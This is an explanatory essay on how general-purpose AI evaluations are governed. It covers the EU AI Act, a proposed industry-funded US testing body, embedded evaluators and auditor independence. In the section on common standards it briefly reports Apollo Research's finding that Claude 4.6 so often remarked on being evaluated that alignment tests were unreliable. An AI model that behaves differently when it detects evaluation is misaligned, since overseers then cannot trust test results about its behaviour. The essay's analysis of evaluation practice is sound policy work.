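The EU's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test, not a fault in the set-up), external validity and reproducibility (another team can get the same result with the same method).

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists practices, from design to documentation, that could support all three. But these are properties of any good test. Two developers could both satisfy the code using different items, prompts and graders, and a buyer still couldn't compare their scores.

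Developers also have to write a report on each model that covers their evaluation methods, the conditions of any adversarial testing and how they assessed systemic risks. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, points out that a company can write this report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. Writing it for wider use could spread a common way of reporting without a treaty.

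A bad result has more serious consequences in the EU than under any of the voluntary schemes. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, require changes, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to respond before being fined and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Companies that build products on the model can file a complaint.

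The Commission drafted detailed procedures for these cases in March 2026. Uuk (2026), of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, welcomed parts of the draft but made seven recommendations meant to make the evaluations rigorous and independent.

Formal technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC moved TR 42106, an overview of how to benchmark the quality of AI systems, to the publication stage. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular model performs. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act, but they missed their original deadline of April 2025.

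No law in force by early December 2026 appears to prescribe one common test for advanced models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but they choose the tests. China's 2024 security requirements for public chatbots come closer. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. But providers can write their own questions, so two chatbots may pass tests of very different difficulty.

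### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body that would test the most advanced models. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and a model that reaches certain scores on them counts as "frontier-class".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
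3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter, and replaces those that are outdated or saturated.
5. Once the protocol has proved effective, a frontier-class model has to pass it before its developer can release it in the US.

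The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, and industry would provide most of the money. Developers would help design the first tests, and the body would later write its own hidden tests. Involving developers is practical because a new body would have few experts, but the companies would then know a lot about the first tests they had to take. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the protocol had proved effective, how a developer or an outsider could appeal, or whether the body would publish its results.

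The first step could also distort scores. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which would give small companies a reason to tune their models to the qualifying benchmarks. Once the review becomes mandatory, some developers may instead aim to score just below the threshold.

Hassabis wants an AI standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that oversees US stockbrokers. The firms FINRA regulates fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reports that Hassabis hoped to launch the AI body by the end of the year. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis and two competitors, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, all want outside testing before release and a body that can limit access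 to dangerous systems.

FINRA's record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages as restricted in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk firms. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding fault. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Government supervision evidently did not prevent these problems.

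An AI body could depend on its members even more than FINRA, which has thousands of member firms and which brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. If five AI companies funded a voluntary body equally, it would lose 20% of its income if one left. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme mandatory.

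Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes guidance on safety testing but does not rank its members on a common test. MLCommons, another industry body, goes further by running AILuminate's hidden test itself and having competitors review one another's MLPerf results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

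1. Evaluators control what they write. No AI company owns them, gives them other significant business or pays them according to their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
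4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding continues after them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

These conditions are specific enough for an outsider to check a contract against them, if the contract is public. The second and third are especially useful for contesting a result, because a reader would learn that two evaluators had disagreed and why. METR and two other organisations have begun using AEF-1, a related standard that the letter recommends as an example.

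The letter does not try to standardise the tests, so two evaluators could meet all five conditions and still produce scores that nobody can compare. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, good access does not make a poor test valid.

The table compares the main arrangements. For the Hassabis proposal and the embedded evaluators, it gives the plan and not current practice.

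| Arrangement | Who writes the protocol | Who runs it | Who pays | Who can object | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Its staff, after public comment on draft guidance | Its staff | Taxpayers | Anyone, but only to draft guidance | No automatic penalty |
| International network | Its member institutes | The institutes, jointly | Governments | No public procedure | Changes to the institutes' methods |
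| EU code and AI Act | Developers, within the code's requirements | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | Developers and taxpayers | Developers, and companies that build on the model | Required changes, fines or limits on sale |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first with developers | The body, with federal agencies | Mostly industry | Not specified | No penalty at first, later no US release |
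| MLCommons | Its members | Members or MLCommons, depending on the test | Mostly members | Mainly members | Correction or withdrawal of the result |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | The evaluators | Not specified | Other evaluators can publish a different view | Publication and a report to the company's board |

The arrangements that let the most people object tend to have the weakest penalties. Anyone can comment on a US draft, but the draft is not binding. An EU decision can cost a developer billions, and the developer has a correspondingly strong right to object, but a researcher who only thinks the test was poor has much less standing.

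### Independence and expertise

Developers have good reasons to test their own models. They know which settings work, can test before release and can afford to repeat tests many times. But a company that chooses the test, runs it and reports the score has many chances to favour itself, even without intending to.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected over 100,000 results reported by developers and outsiders, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

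A different prompt or token limit could explain many of these differences, so they do not prove that developers inflate their scores. Readers usually cannot find out what caused them. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to repeat a run, such as the temperature and prompt. The outsiders had filled in only 16.6%, so independence alone is clearly not enough to make evaluators document their work.

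*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work from the proposal. This shows that outside evaluators have interests too, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the argument.

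The reported result can depend on who chooses the auditor. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 3%, and five auditors would report rates that vary around this with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, because some mark more strictly than others. A developer that knows their habits can hire the most lenient one and expect a reported rate of about 2.4%. If someone else assigns an auditor at random, the expected rate is 3%. Letting the developer choose therefore has the same effect as letting it test five versions of a model and publish only the best score.

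In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, set minimum standards for them and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, so an auditor would not depend on pleasing one client. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to testing by a government agency partly because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise.

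The clearinghouse is the most convincing answer to the conflict of interest, but it has two weaknesses. If the fee is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. The clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, so it could face political pressure much as CAISSI could. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring all frontier developers to take part and making the clearinghouse publish its assignments and the auditors' reports.

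### The comparison with crash tests

The Associated Press and the Federation of American Scientists compare AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national standards, crashes cars with dummies inside, and analyses and publishes the data, so buyers can look up the results without having to trust the manufacturer.

The comparison still leaves room for self-testing. American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency checks only some of them. This is tolerable because the standards are public and someone else also tests the cars and publishes the results. AI developers' own tests would likewise be more useful if an outside body repeated a sample of them and published the scores.

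The agency can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. An outside AI evaluator can buy access to a released model, but needs the developer's cooperation to test it before release or without its safeguards. A company can also update a model overnight, while a car stays much the same after the test.

Money is less of an obstacle because insurers and large buyers of AI could pay for tests, as well as the government and the companies that build AI. American insurers already fund their own crash-test institute because they lose money when cars injure people. Insurers and large buyers of AI have a similar interest in accurate results, and they don't depend on a system getting a good score.

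The US government currently meets half of this standard, since it publishes draft methods but has stopped publishing its assessments of models. For the hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409, the method is classified as well. The risk of contamination justifies keeping the test items secret, but it doesn't justify withholding every score.

### One standard or several

The main argument for a single standard is that if every developer ran the same protocol, buyers could compare models directly and no developer could choose the test that made its own model look best. A shared protocol would also spread the cost of upkeep, and regulators in several countries could use the same results.

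The first of three main objections to common standards is that they could lock in weak methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes AI auditing as immature. It cites Apollo Research, which found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo's tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A standard written a few years earlier would probably not have dealt with this problem. The network's 2024 exercise is another warning, because its members used the GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 benchmarks even though they already thought both were probably saturated.

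Frequent revision, such as Hassabis's quarterly updates, would reduce this problem but weaken comparability, the main reason for having one standard.

Another objection is that large companies could capture the standard. They can spare staff for committees and are likely to favour tests that suit their own models. Compliance also takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. A $3 million evaluation is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 15% for one that earns $20 million. Hassabis's plan limits this burden by exempting models below the frontier. It does less to limit large companies' influence, since the first developers to qualify would help write the tests for later ones.

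The third objection is that developers would train for the one test that counts. Car makers have done something similar. In 2012, the insurers' institute began testing crashes at the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars, which made them safer, but mainly on that side. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating.

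A single standard also means one mistake affects everyone. Suppose each of three protocols has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If a shared flaw makes them all miss it together, the chance is still 20%. For real protocols, the chance is somewhere in between, because they often use similar items and graders.

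One reply to these objections is to standardise the reporting and allow several protocols. In the format that Reuel and colleagues propose, each score has an identifier with up to five levels. For GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", these are the benchmark family (MATH), the collection (run by Artificial Analysis), the benchmark (MATH-500), the section (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). A reader can then see whether two scores labelled "MATH" come from the same test. The format also shows which settings are missing, where set-ups differ and whether the developer reported the score.

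This leaves room for new methods and makes it harder to pass off different tests as the same one. But it doesn't show which of two protocols is better, and developers could still choose the one that makes their systems look better. Evaluators may also leave much of the form empty. Reuel and colleagues made every field optional to encourage adoption, and the documentation they found for the median benchmark covered only 10.7% of the fields.

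The network's members agree that report templates are useful but, according to AISI, disagree on how flexible they should be. A reasonable compromise would be to require a few items (the model version, prompt, settings, grader, number of attempts, and who paid) and leave the rest optional. Developers could also run one small common test under fixed conditions alongside the tests they choose. Buyers could then compare systems directly on at least that test, and developers would gain less by training for it because it would be only part of the evidence.
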